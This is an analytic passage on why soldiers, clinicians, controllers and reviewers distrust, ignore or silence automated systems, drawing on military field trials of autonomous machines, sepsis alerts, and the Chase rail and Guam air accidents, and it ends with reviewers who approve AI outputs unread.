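The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) took 30 years to get from its first research flights to the fleet. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air-safety investigators, treats the delay as a case of deadly distrust. Distrust probably contributed, but Niedober and colleagues describe other causes in their history of the system. The first version covered only some flight conditions and had no digital map, and by 1996 the Air Force had run out of money for the work. Sweden then joined the project, and flight tests continued until 2001. A major turning point came only in 2003, when the defence secretary ordered the services to halve their accidents. A study then found that warning systems had not reduced ground collisions, and that the fighter fleet could meet the target only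 with Auto-GCAS.

### Why two failed and one succeeded

| | DCGS-A | IVAS, 2022 version | Auto-GCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Failed its 2012 test; found the hidden clues in 2015 | Worse than existing equipment | Up to 15 aircraft saved |
| Burden on the user | Long training, frequent failures, constant data entry | Headaches, nausea and neck strain | Almost none until it activates |
| Alternatives | Palantir, spreadsheets, older tools | Existing night-vision goggles | Warnings, which need a conscious pilot |
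| Users' voice | Many requests for a rival refused | Frequent surveys with no pass mark | Pilots' reactions set the activation time |

Poor performance is enough to explain why soldiers rejected IVAS, but not why users put parts of DCGS-A aside, since they were still doing so in a test that the system passed. Consultation alone didn't secure acceptance. The Army surveyed soldiers about IVAS repeatedly, and they still rejected it. The engineers behind Auto-GCAS turned pilots' reactions into a numerical requirement that the system had to meet, which seems to have mattered more than how often users were consulted.

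Auto-GCAS was also easier to keep using. It is the only one of the three systems that acts on its own, so a pilot relies on it by doing nothing. An analyst has to decide to use DCGS-A many times a day, and each time could open a spreadsheet instead. Even a pilot with serious doubts about Auto-GCAS might leave it on, since it rarely intervenes and nothing else would save him if he passed out.

The three systems differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. The 2015 test of DCGS-A allows a cleaner comparison, because the same unit, with the same training and under the same command, kept some parts of a system and dropped others. It abandoned the sensor-request tool that the Army had ordered it to use, but in two weeks it posted 5,600 items to the network through which DCGS-A shares intelligence. The time each tool took and the availability of something quicker explain this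 pattern fairly well, while a general dislike of the system, or of being told to use it, would not.

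## Field trials of soldiers with autonomous machines

A pilot relies on automatic ground-collision avoidance by leaving it alone, but soldiers with an armed robotic vehicle have more to decide, including who drives it, who aims its gun and when to take over from the software. Armies study these decisions in human–autonomy teaming trials, in which soldiers carry out a realistic task with a machine that does part of it. Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020) write in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* that the members of such a team must depend on each other, so a robot that soldiers leave behind is no longer part of the team.

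Most of these trials use prototypes, so designers can still act on what soldiers tell them. Researchers can also watch soldiers start or stop relying on a machine, which is much harder to do during a war.

### How researchers measure trust in the field

Researchers usually measure soldiers' trust with a questionnaire after the exercise. Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, point out that this captures trust at one moment and misses changes during a mission. If a soldier trusts a robot all morning, loses the radio link to it at noon and fills in the form at four, her single rating won't show when or why her trust changed. Researchers therefore also collect other evidence.

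| Method | What researchers record | What else could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Ratings of how safe, dependable or trustworthy the machine is | A bad final hour, or a confusing question |
| Manual control | How often and for how long soldiers take over from the software | Driving by hand may be faster |
| Crew speech | Who talks to whom, how much and in what words | The difficulty of the task |
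| After-action review | What the crew say when they discuss the exercise afterwards | Reluctance to contradict a superior |
| Physiology and facial expression | Heart rate, sweating, pupil size, smiles and frowns | Effort, fear or excitement |

Soldiers' use of manual control comes closest to measuring reliance, but researchers are still working out how it relates to trust. The physiological measures are more speculative. Crowell and colleagues tested whether about 300 variables from soldiers in a combat-vehicle simulator correlated with the soldiers' answers to trust questionnaires. Heart rate, breathing rate and some brain signals were among those that correlated with trust in the autonomous systems. But at the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 15 of 300 unrelated variables would appear linked to trust by chance. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and plan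 studies that raise or lower trust to see which measures change with it.

### Wingman on the range and in the simulator

In the US Army's Wingman programme, a crew of five in one Humvee controlled a second, unmanned Humvee armed with a gun. Its software could follow a route, detect possible targets and keep the gun aimed at one, but a person always fired it. In October 2018, one crew of soldiers and one of marines became the first troops to operate it, at Fort Benning, Georgia. In *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)*, Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2019) recorded the crews' opinions and kept a log of what went wrong.

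The log shows that the crew had good reason to distrust the gun. It misfired several times. Once it fired so high that the crew had to stop the engagement, and once it kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch. Crew members said the weapon's unreliability made them feel unsafe, and that losing the connection to the robot damaged their trust in it.

The gun also tended to jump when the gunner armed it, partly because of a design decision. Troops normally disarm a weapon between targets, which the engineers had not expected. If the gunner then pressed the switch in the handle to move the gun, the software entered a surveillance mode that raised the barrel. The jump looked like a malfunction to the gunner, but the software was working as designed. The engineers later disabled the surveillance mode.

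Despite all this, both crews wanted more automation. The simulator's software swung the gun towards a target automatically, and they asked for it on the real vehicle, where they had to aim with a joystick. So their distrust covered the gun and the radio link but not automatic aiming. However, they had mainly seen the aiming software work in a simulator. On the real vehicle that week, an elevation fault made it inaccurate, so the crews may have trusted it too much.

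Each gunnery run had seven engagements, scored out of 100 with a pass mark of 70. On the final day the soldiers scored 677 out of 700 without ammunition and 563 with it, and the marines scored 579 and 327. Live fire exposed the gun's faults, which probably explains part of the gap.

Trust was higher in a later simulator study that Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020) reported in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*. They analysed results from 24 West Point cadets who had volunteered through a psychology course. In each pair, one cadet drove a simulated robot and the other operated its gun, while a retired Army gunner acted as commander. After 55 minutes, including five of training, the cadets' average ratings of their readiness, confidence and trust were mostly between 5.3 and 5.8 out of 7. Trust in the weapon software was lower, at about 4.5.

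The U.S. Army announced that crew members and AI agents had "demonstrated trust and cohesion while working together". The cadets reported trust but passed only 58 of their 120 engagements. Pairs who hit targets faster in the second exercise tended to trust the weapon software more. The study calls this correlation significant, although its p-value of 0.06 is just above the usual 0.05 limit.

The facial measurements were harder still to interpret. In the second exercise, drivers whose faces the software rated as showing more disgust also reported feeling more positive. The researchers suggest that the drivers were frustrated with a monotonous role, but the software may have misread their faces.

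The cadets had less reason for distrust than the crews at Fort Benning, because a simulated gun that keeps firing can't hurt anyone. High trust in a simulator is therefore weak evidence that troops will trust the real vehicle.

### Robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson

In 2020, soldiers from a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, tried a more elaborate version of the same idea. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) describe the trial in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*. Eight soldiers controlled armed robotic vehicles from inside modified armoured vehicles, with an operator and a gunner for each robot. Four more soldiers crewed the armoured vehicles. They had all practised in simulators and then on the actual vehicles.

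Four robot crews took part in the live-fire evaluation, which used the same scoring as Wingman.

| Robot crew | Total score, out of 700 | Engagements passed, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 684 | 7 |
| 4 | 600 | 6 |
| 6 | 685 | 7 |
| 7 | 299 | 3 |

Crew 7 was the least experienced and took too long to find and hit its targets. The other three crews did well, yet trust was low, especially among the operators. Crew 3's engagement scores actually add up to 689, so one of the published figures is probably a misprint.

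| Average rating | Robot operators | Robot gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the awareness systems, such as all-round cameras (0–100) | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| The robot is trustworthy (1–7) | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| The robot is safe (1–7) | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| The robot's autonomous capability (1–7) | 1.43 | 2.00 |

The soldiers could score well in gunnery despite their low trust in the software because they did many tasks by hand. They were slow to adopt the new technology even after substantial training. Their scores reflect their own skill as well as the quality of the machines, and don't show that the software deserved more trust or that the soldiers were wrong to avoid it. To call this disuse, researchers would need to know how the same crews would have scored if they had let the software do more.

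The soldiers had practical reasons to take over. In after-action reviews, they said they were unsure whether the systems were reliable, and faulty displays had made it harder to see the vehicle's surroundings. The Army had also limited the robot's self-driving speed for safety, so even an operator who fully trusted the software might have driven by hand to reach a firing position sooner. Intelligence analysts at Fort Bliss similarly used a spreadsheet because it was faster than the official tool.

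The gunners gave the robot's autonomy a low rating even though they never used it to drive. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If so, one operator's bad experience could make crewmates distrust autonomy they have never used. But the gunners worked alongside the operators and may have seen the driving software fail. They also rated the robot's safety and trustworthiness about two points higher than the operators did, so they had not simply adopted the operators' opinion of the whole machine.

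Recordings of what operators told gunners could help settle this. Brewer and colleagues transcribed four gunnery runs, but their published analysis counts types of words. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", made up 6 to 8 per cent of the speech in most runs and about 4 per cent in the lowest-scoring one, compared with 2.7 per cent in ordinary language. Crews good at spotting targets probably talk more about what they see, whatever they think of the robot.

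These averages also come from very few people. The operators' average ratings of the robot are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven completed forms. Ratings of the awareness systems had standard deviations of around 30 points, so some soldiers must have trusted them far more than others did.

### A robot dog at West Point

At West Point, 357 cadets took part in a much larger trial during their summer field training. Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira describe it in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the academy. Platoons received Spot, a four-legged robot that has cameras and can climb stairs, and could use or ignore it. About three in four cadets had never trained with a robot. The researchers spent only a couple of minutes explaining what Spot could do, to avoid influencing how the cadets used it.

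Some cadets had the robot Spot available for a raid on a group of buildings, but most did not trust it enough to use it until near the end. Many rolled their eyes at it, and some platoons left it behind or brought it only as a backup. Others began to give it orders near the objective, where its cameras let them see the enemy from a safe distance. It then went ahead of them, climbed stairs and helped to clear rooms. One cadet said that it had walked through an area with a trip mine that would otherwise have caused a casualty.

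Other cadets had to attack an enemy vehicle after a long walk through thick undergrowth. Some were excited at first, and one compared their robot, Spot, to the Terminator. But it was noisy enough to warn the enemy, struggled with the terrain and walked more slowly than they did. They lost trust in it and eventually abandoned it.

The cadets' first impressions were a poor guide to what they did later. Many on the raid were sceptical at first but came to rely on Spot, and some on the attack gave up on it after starting out enthusiastic. Surveys of people who have not yet worked with a robot are therefore limited evidence of how they would treat one. Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* (2020) cites a survey of 800 Australian officer cadets and midshipmen as evidence that front-line personnel are more apprehensive about robots than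 their commanders. They may well be, but a cadet's willingness to use a robot could change from one mission to the next.

In both exercises, a researcher steered Spot by remote control. When cadets gave it spoken orders, such as to crouch behind a tree, the researcher made it respond as if it had understood. This method, which psychologists call a Wizard of Oz study, kept the robot's behaviour consistent but also gave it a person's grasp of language and tactics. Cadets on the raid therefore came to rely partly on abilities that the robot did not have. On the attack, the noise came from the robot itself, and most of the slowness probably did too, although the researcher's steering may have added to it. The trial is better evidence about why soldiers would abandon such a robot than about whether they would trust one that had to interpret orders by itself.

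It is also unclear how much of the trust was in the robot rather than its operator. *The Influence of Operator Trust on Human-Robot Interaction Within Teams* (2024), a study of Spot in military training, found that people who trusted the robot's human operator more also trusted the robot more, relied on it more and were more willing to use it again. This fits the suggestion from Fort Carson that attitudes spread within a team. But the finding is a correlation, and seeing the robot do well may also make people think better of its operator.

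Segars and Rovira do not say how many platoons used or abandoned Spot, so it is unclear how common either response was. As part of the West Point research, 55 cadets from squads with access to the robot completed questionnaires. Those who found it likeable tended to trust it more, and so, to a lesser extent, did those who found it intelligent or safe. Trust had no clear relationship with how human or lifelike the robot seemed. The sample excluded cadets who had no contact with the robot, including any whose platoons had decided against using it.

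### Armed drones that broke

The Pentagon set up a centre in 2023 to work out how to measure whether people's trust in AI matches what it can do. As part of this work, *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data collected from 114 soldiers at six events. These ranged from a tabletop war game to live exercises with drones that drop munitions and a four-legged robot that carries a gun.

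At one live event, Mezzacappa and colleagues split 18 soldiers into three groups, with the drone succeeding to a different degree for each. Comparing the groups could show how much a failure reduces trust, which is hard to learn when every crew has the same unreliable machine. But the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned before the planned live fire at targets, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it adjusted its sights and completed a practice round. In 2025, the researchers were still analysing their data and had not published the soldiers' levels of trust.

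The researchers found a problem with their own questionnaire. They had written it because existing questionnaires came mostly from research on civilians or on young military personnel with little field experience, and did not cover topics such as covering fire or shooting one's own side. They analysed the responses with factor analysis, which groups questions that people answer in similar ways. Three of the groups made sense: whether the device followed the plan and worked, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with a human soldier. In the fourth, positive questions about trust counted in the wrong direction. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, perhaps because some items were confusing or combined two questions.

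Other trials used different questionnaires, so this does not invalidate the ratings from Fort Carson, but it is a reason not to read too much into a figure such as 1.57 out of 7. The gap between operators and gunners is more informative because both groups answered the same questions about the same machine. Barth (2026) reports that the laboratory behind the new questionnaire combines soldiers' feedback with performance data and physiological measurements, so it should depend less on any one set of questions.

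Air combat demonstrations have so far dealt with the more basic problem of whether a pilot can direct a drone while flying. *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities* (Kuper, 2025) describes one in which an F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 drone in flight. Even so, pilots may ignore the drone in combat if they are free to.

Training might help soldiers judge when a machine is wrong. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that cadets can learn to be more appropriately sceptical of AI. That research was about chatbots, whose answers cadets can often check elsewhere. When a robot reports that a building is empty, a soldier outside may be able to check only by going in.

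### From a trial to an order

None of these trials involved a real enemy. A West Point cadet who wrongly relied on the robot risked a poor result in a graded exercise, but the same mistake in combat could kill someone. Which way this biases the results is unclear, because real danger might make soldiers more eager to send a machine through the door first but less willing to trust it when it finds nothing.

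The machines will also change. Much of the distrust at Fort Benning and Fort Carson came from specific faults that engineers can fix, such as a gun that jumped or a display that froze. But if opinions spread within crews, soldiers who remember the prototype may lead crewmates who have used only the improved version to distrust it.

Army researchers also ran or helped to run most of these trials of Army technology. Ralph Brewer, who played the commander in the Wingman simulator study, is an author of the reports on all three gunnery trials. Those reports describe faults and low trust, so there is little sign that he and his colleagues hid bad news. A separate team might still have judged the cadets' 55 minutes less favourably.

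These trials differed most from real service in that soldiers could set the machine aside without disobeying anyone. The simulator cadets had volunteered, the West Point platoons could ignore Spot, the robot dog, and the soldiers at Fort Carson could do tasks by hand. Because they had this choice, their behaviour is fairly good evidence of what they thought of the machines. If a commander had ordered every platoon to take Spot, the cadets on the attack would probably have kept it with them through the undergrowth to the end, and the platoons that brought it on the raid only as a backup would have fully complied.

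## How non-use causes accidents and weakens oversight

The cadets who left Spot behind at West Point lost, at worst, a scout in an exercise. On a hospital ward or a railway, people can die because someone ignored or silenced a warning that was right. Other harms take longer to appear. Managers may drop older safeguards because they believe staff are using the new system, responses that nobody meant may end up in safety records, and a reviewer may approve an AI's work without reading it. (Staff who turn to unapproved tools can also leak data, but that harm comes from the substitute and not from neglect of the official system.)

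### Slow responses to sepsis alerts

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, alerts clinicians to possible sepsis. When it flags a patient, a clinician is supposed to open a page in the patient's record and confirm or reject the suspicion. In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues published a study of its use at five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest.

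Patients with a prompt confirmation died less often. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, puts the adjusted difference at 3.3 percentage points, or 18.7 per cent in relative terms. These figures imply about 14.3 deaths per 100 patients instead of 17.6. If the prompt response caused the whole difference, it prevented one death for every 30 patients.

But nobody assigned patients to a fast or slow response, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A patient with textbook symptoms is easy to confirm and perhaps easy to treat, while one with a confusing illness might get late treatment under any system. That would make prompt confirmation look more useful than it is. Very sick patients may bias the result the other way, because clinicians notice them quickly and many die anyway. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences they could measure, but their data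 didn't include how puzzling each case seemed to the doctor.

Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* raises another possibility, that having a small or overwhelmed care team both delayed the response to alerts and made patients do worse. Adams replied that such environmental factors had little effect on how clinicians responded. This answers the objection about busy wards fairly well, but not the one about patients whose cases were confusing.

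A doctor who confirms an alert late hasn't necessarily sidelined it, either. The doctor may have read it, started antibiotics at once and left the form for later. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a companion study, reports that clinicians eventually evaluated 89 per cent of 31,591 alerts, but only 73 per cent within three hours. Some of the late responses must have been late paperwork. If the patients in those cases got prompt treatment, the comparison understates how much prompt treatment helps.

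Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, but they test the effect of having an alert rather than the effect of ignoring one. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two such trials. In an emergency department with 598 sepsis patients, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 per cent, though the median wait fell by only four minutes. The effects on mortality in the review came from non-randomised studies.

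Other evidence on deaths is mixed. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19 per cent lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced alerts. A scoping review of nursing-related research, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, includes one randomised study in which sepsis monitoring lowered mortality and another that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. In another evaluation it describes, deaths fell after a hospital introduced its tool, but the benefit became uncertain once the researchers compared the change with a control group. A hospital that credits its alert with the whole fall in deaths since installation may therefore be overstating the alert's effect.

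Ignoring a good sepsis alert probably leads to some deaths, since alerts speed up treatment and early treatment helps. The number of deaths is much less certain. The estimate of 3.3 percentage points comes from one system whose alerts were right unusually often, and clinicians confirmed 38 per cent of the alerts they evaluated.

### The taped whistle at Chase

Accident investigators can sometimes trace harm to one disabled warning, though the clearest cases involve older automation, not AI. On 4 January 1987, three Conrail freight locomotives ran past a stop signal near Chase, Maryland, and onto the track of an Amtrak passenger train travelling at 120 to 125 miles per hour. The collision killed the Amtrak engineer and 15 passengers and injured 174 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported what it found in the Conrail cab in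 *Rear-end Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94* (1988).

A display in the cab repeated the trackside signals. If a signal became more restrictive and the engineer didn't acknowledge it by pressing and releasing a pedal, a whistle sounded at 95 to 105 decibels. Someone had wrapped the whistle tightly in duct tape, and investigators who tested it couldn't hear it over the idling engine of a neighbouring locomotive.

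The whistle should have sounded first at a signal 10,318 feet before the stop signal, nearly two minutes away at 60 miles per hour, and again with 4,450 feet to go. The engineer braked less than 2,000 feet from the stop signal, far too late at 64 miles per hour. He put on the emergency brakes when he finally saw the signal, which suggests he might also have responded to a whistle about a minute and a half earlier.

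The NTSB listed the taped whistle as a contributing factor. It said the probable cause was the engineer's impairment from marijuana, together with the lack of any device that would stop the train automatically if he missed a signal. The brakeman, whose only job en route was to watch the track and signals, had not warned him. The crew had skipped or botched the required tests before departure, and the federal railway regulator had supervised the companies poorly. The Amtrak train was also going well above its 105-mile-per-hour limit, which made the crash worse.

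Nobody established who taped the whistle. The crew had time to do it, but the last documented test of that locomotive's cab signals was 19 days before the crash, and someone else may have muted the whistle after that test. Federal inspectors later reportedly found six to eight taped whistles on other Conrail locomotives. The taping was quiet non-use, probably for comfort. The NTSB noted that the sound could be irritating, and there is no sign that anyone thought the whistle gave false information.

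A muted alarm can be more dangerous to the next crew than to the person who muted it, who knows it won't sound. In 1979 a brakeman on the Union Pacific Railroad stuffed a rag in a similar whistle. A relief crew took over the train, passed a restrictive signal and hit another train, killing two people. The NTSB recommended brakes that apply automatically if an engineer fails to acknowledge a signal. Union Pacific fitted them, but eight years later none of Conrail's 1,300 road freight locomotives had them.

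### The inhibited warning at Guam

In August 1997 Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit high ground about three nautical miles from the airport at Guam. *Boeing 747-300*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), puts the death toll at 228 of the 254 people on board. The FAA, which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, had software at Guam that was meant to catch this error. The software compared each aircraft's altitude with the terrain and its approach path, and alerted controllers if the aircraft was too low so that they could radio the crew.

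The FAA suppressed the warning within 54 nautical miles of the radar because it had sounded so often without good reason. The warning then worked only between 54 and 55 miles out, so it was off over about 96 per cent of the area it was supposed to protect. The change took effect in February 1995 and was meant to be temporary, but it was still in place two and a half years later. FAA inspectors noted the suppression in 1995 only as information, which required no follow-up, and did not mention it in their 1997 inspection.

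Investigators ran the flight through the software with its original settings and found that the software would have given a visual and an audible warning 64 seconds before impact. They concluded that this was enough time for the approach controller to tell the airport tower, the tower to tell the crew, and the crew to climb.

The calculation shows only that the message could have arrived in time. The original settings had produced so many false alarms, and the approach controller had stopped watching the flight after handing it to the tower. He might have responded to the alarm immediately or dismissed it as another false one. The study of US en-route controllers described earlier is mildly reassuring, because those who received more false alerts responded to true ones just as fast.

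The NTSB's *Controlled flight into terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* attributes the crash mainly to the flight crew. The captain, who was tired, briefed and flew the approach badly, and the other two crew members failed to check him. The airline's inadequate training and the suppressed warning also contributed.

At Guam, the FAA sidelined a warning it had installed itself, without any rebellion by front-line users. The local control facility asked for the change, a regional office approved it and FAA technicians wrote the software. The false alarms were a real problem, but the FAA could have reduced them without sidelining the warning. Seventeen days after the crash, it restored the warning with adjusted settings that gave fewer false alerts, though controllers still got about 18 nuisance alarms a day.

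### When managers remove the old safeguard

An ignored system can leave people less safe than if nobody had bought it, provided that something else disappeared when it arrived. In the invented hospital, 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and the system detects 80 per cent of them, or 16. Suppose that prompt action saves half of the patients it detects. If *a* is the share of correct alerts on which staff act, then

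patients saved = 20 × 0.8 × 0.5 × *a* = 8*a*

Before the system arrived, a senior nurse walked round the wards twice a shift looking for patients who seemed to be getting worse, and this saved four of the 20. Managers cancelled her rounds because the system could save eight.

| Share of correct alerts on which staff act | Patients saved | Compared with the old round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 4 more |
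| 75% | 6 | 2 more |
| 50% | 4 | No difference |
| 25% | 2 | 2 fewer |
| 10% | 0.8 | 3.2 fewer |

The ward is worse off if staff act on fewer than half of the correct alerts. This threshold is higher when the old safeguard was more effective. If the round had saved six patients, staff would have to act on three-quarters of the correct alerts for the ward to break even.

A dashboard that counts recorded responses doesn't show managers whether nurses act on the alerts. If nurses record a response to 95 per cent of alerts but act on only a quarter of the correct ones, managers will think the system saves 7.6 patients when it saves two. They will believe that cancelling the round was a success, and may look for other rounds to cancel.

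Patient safety depends on the share of correct alerts that nurses act on, not the share of all alerts. The nurse who set aside alerts with a harmless explanation, such as a racing pulse after climbing stairs, acted on only 56 per cent of the total. But she acted on about 15 of the 16 correct ones, so her patients lose almost nothing. A colleague who ignores the same number at random misses about seven of the 16. A manager who knows only the overall rate can't tell whether it was safe to cancel the round.

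Keeping the round would protect the ward against both kinds of nurse. If the round and the system find patients independently, together they save 4 + 6.4*a* patients, where *a* is the share of correct alerts that staff act on, so the total is never below four. Even if staff acted on only a quarter of correct alerts, the ward would save 5.6 patients, compared with two without the round. But the round takes staff time, and managers may have bought the system to save that time.

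### Cameras on a mental health ward

The nearest real case comes from Essex, England. The BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units* describes Oxevision, a system of infrared sensors and cameras that monitors patients alone in their rooms and alerts staff to signs of distress or unusual activity. Half of the public trusts that run England's mental health services have used it.

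Morgan-Rose Hart, a teenager with autism, died after staff found her unresponsive in her bathroom on an Essex ward in July 2022. The coroner's report, *Morgan-Rose Hart* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), says staff had muted or reset alerts from the Oxevision monitoring system without following the correct procedures. She was alone for about 50 minutes after someone reset a red alert. *Morgan-Rose Hart*, an inquest summary by barristers at Doughty Street Chambers, says staff were carrying out observations mainly through Oxevision, against the trust's policy, and most of them had no training in it. She was supposed to be checked every hour, but nobody saw her in person between about 14:06 and 16:20, and staff had falsified the records.

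Staff on this ward relied on the cameras too much, using them in place of visits to patients, and too little, silencing the alerts that might have made up for the missing visits. The patient was supposed to have two safeguards, hourly checks and an electronic monitor, and each could have made the other seem less urgent. The inquest also found failings unrelated to the cameras, including that staff did not raise her level of observation after she tried to take unescorted leave that morning.

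Here staff dropped the visits, whereas in the invented hospital managers cancelled the round. Patient Safety Learning's *Prevention of Future Deaths report* (2023) reproduces the coroner's concern that some staff may have been using Oxevision instead of face-to-face observations. The Lampard Inquiry's *Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence Paper* (2026), written for a public inquiry into deaths in Essex mental health services, quotes another trust's procedure that warned against this. The procedure called the system a "safety net" between required observations and not a replacement for them. Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* reports that campaigners told the inquiry staff had relied on the cameras instead of human checks and that some patients died as a result.

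Some evidence suggests that managers expected the cameras to replace staff time. Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* quotes an internal report in which Oxford Health, another trust, said it had approved the purchase because of "potential savings from reducing staffing". The trust told Novara that the system had not replaced any care and so had saved no money. If that is right, the plan to reduce staffing did not lead to harm, at least at Oxford.

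### Responses that nobody meant

A false entry can mislead people long after the shift ends. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* says that TREWS "learns from provider behavior over time", so what clinicians do can affect its later predictions. This is useful when they mean what they enter, but the system may also learn from clicks made only to clear the screen.

Suppose the invented hospital retrains its model on nurses' responses. Of 114 alerts, 16 are correct. Nurses dismiss four in five alerts unread by clicking "no sign of deterioration", and judge the rest accurately. The hospital will then record about three alerts as correct instead of 16, and the system's positive predictive value will appear to be 3 per cent instead of 14. A developer who believes the records might raise the alert threshold or train the model to ignore the patterns that preceded 13 real deteriorations.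 The system would then miss more patients, which would give nurses a better reason to ignore it.

The opposite error occurs if dismissing an alert requires a written reason but confirming it takes one click. Nurses in a hurry will confirm false alerts too, and the system will seem more accurate than it is. In both cases, the recorded responses depend partly on which option is quicker to enter.

Developers can reduce the problem by training models on what happened to patients instead of on what nurses clicked, but those records also reflect staff behaviour. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the Epic sepsis model's success rate was 87 per cent overall but only 53 per cent on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, because the model had partly learned to detect doctors' suspicions. The doctors were doing their jobs, not sidelining the system, but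 the case shows how easily a model can pick up staff habits.

Accident investigators also encounter unreliable safety reports. The crew at Chase said they had tested the cab signals at both ends of the locomotives, but the NTSB doubted this because the event recorder showed that the locomotives hadn't moved as the test required. In Essex, the inquest uncovered the false observation records only after a death. A hospital that reviews its monitoring system each year from the staff's own entries has no independent check like the event recorder, and may conclude that the system is working.

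Falsified entries are well documented, but the harm from retraining AI systems on them is inferred from how such systems learn. There seems to be no published case in which investigators traced a patient's injury to such retraining.

### Reviewers who stop reading

Ignoring a sepsis alert takes away its influence, but ignoring an AI system that acts unless someone objects gives it more. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant drafts discharge letters to family doctors, and a planner must approve each one. She thinks the assistant is useless and the letters are a formality, so she approves them unread. This gives the assistant complete control over what the family doctors are told. A colleague who approved the letters unread because she trusted the assistant completely would pass the same errors and leave the same log.

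Many rules depend on people reviewing what AI systems produce. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), this includes watching for anomalies, staying alert to automation bias, interpreting outputs, and being able to override or reverse them. Someone who no longer reads the outputs can do these things only by luck. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the result "fictional human oversight" and recommends testing whether reviewers have the time, expertise, evidence and authority to do the job.

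A reviewer may stop reading because there is too much to read. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) models this as a problem of capacity and concludes that review becomes nominal once output persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. Suppose the assistant produces 200 letters a day, 2 per cent of them contain a serious error, and a careful reading takes six minutes. The planner can read 80 in eight hours. If she spots 90 per cent of the errors in those, she catches about 1.4 of the day's four. When output doubles to 400, she catches no more than before, and the number she misses rises from about 2.6 to 6.6, although the log shows that she approved every letter on both days.

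Hiring more reviewers would solve this, but it would use up the time the assistant was supposed to save. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that this conflict is unavoidable for general-purpose AI, because a human would have to repeat the automated analysis to check it. That seems too strong for tasks where checking is much quicker than doing, such as confirming that a quoted regulation exists. It is more persuasive for a summary of 500 pages of evidence, where the reviewer can't tell what is missing without reading every page.

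Employers depend heavily on human review of AI systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their checks but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic tests instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A reviewer who has stopped trying would presumably catch fewer defects than these participants did, though she might be less confident in her checks.

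An employer can't tell from accuracy figures how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites another study in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first system's output and 29.6 per cent of the second's. An employer who staffed review of the first system according to the second's needs would have about a quarter too few reviewers.

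There is little evidence from ordinary workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that most research on oversight either used artificial checking tasks or was largely conceptual, and *LAAF* (2026) reports that independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have mostly been done under simulated conditions. So it is not known how many reviewers have stopped reading the outputs they approve, or how many of them stopped because of distrust rather than volume or too much trust. Most audits look at disagreements, where the reviewer has read at least some of the output. An employer could learn about its own staff by rechecking a sample of the outputs they approved, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends as a way to detect rubber-stamping.

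### When ignoring a system prevents harm

The harm calculation above assumed that acting on a false alert was harmless. In the invented hospital, 98 alerts are false, so a policy of treating every patient who triggers an alert would give 98 patients treatment they don't need. If one in ten of them suffers harm as grave as the deaths the system prevents, full obedience saves eight patients and gravely harms about ten. The harm equals the benefit when needless treatment gravely harms 8 in 98, or about 8 per cent. Above that rate, nurses who ignore the policy altogether do less damage than nurses who follow it, and nurses who check the patient first, as Adam Hart did in Nevada, do better than either.

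Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County may also have prevented harm by using their own judgement instead of following faulty risk scores from the algorithm their organisation had given them.

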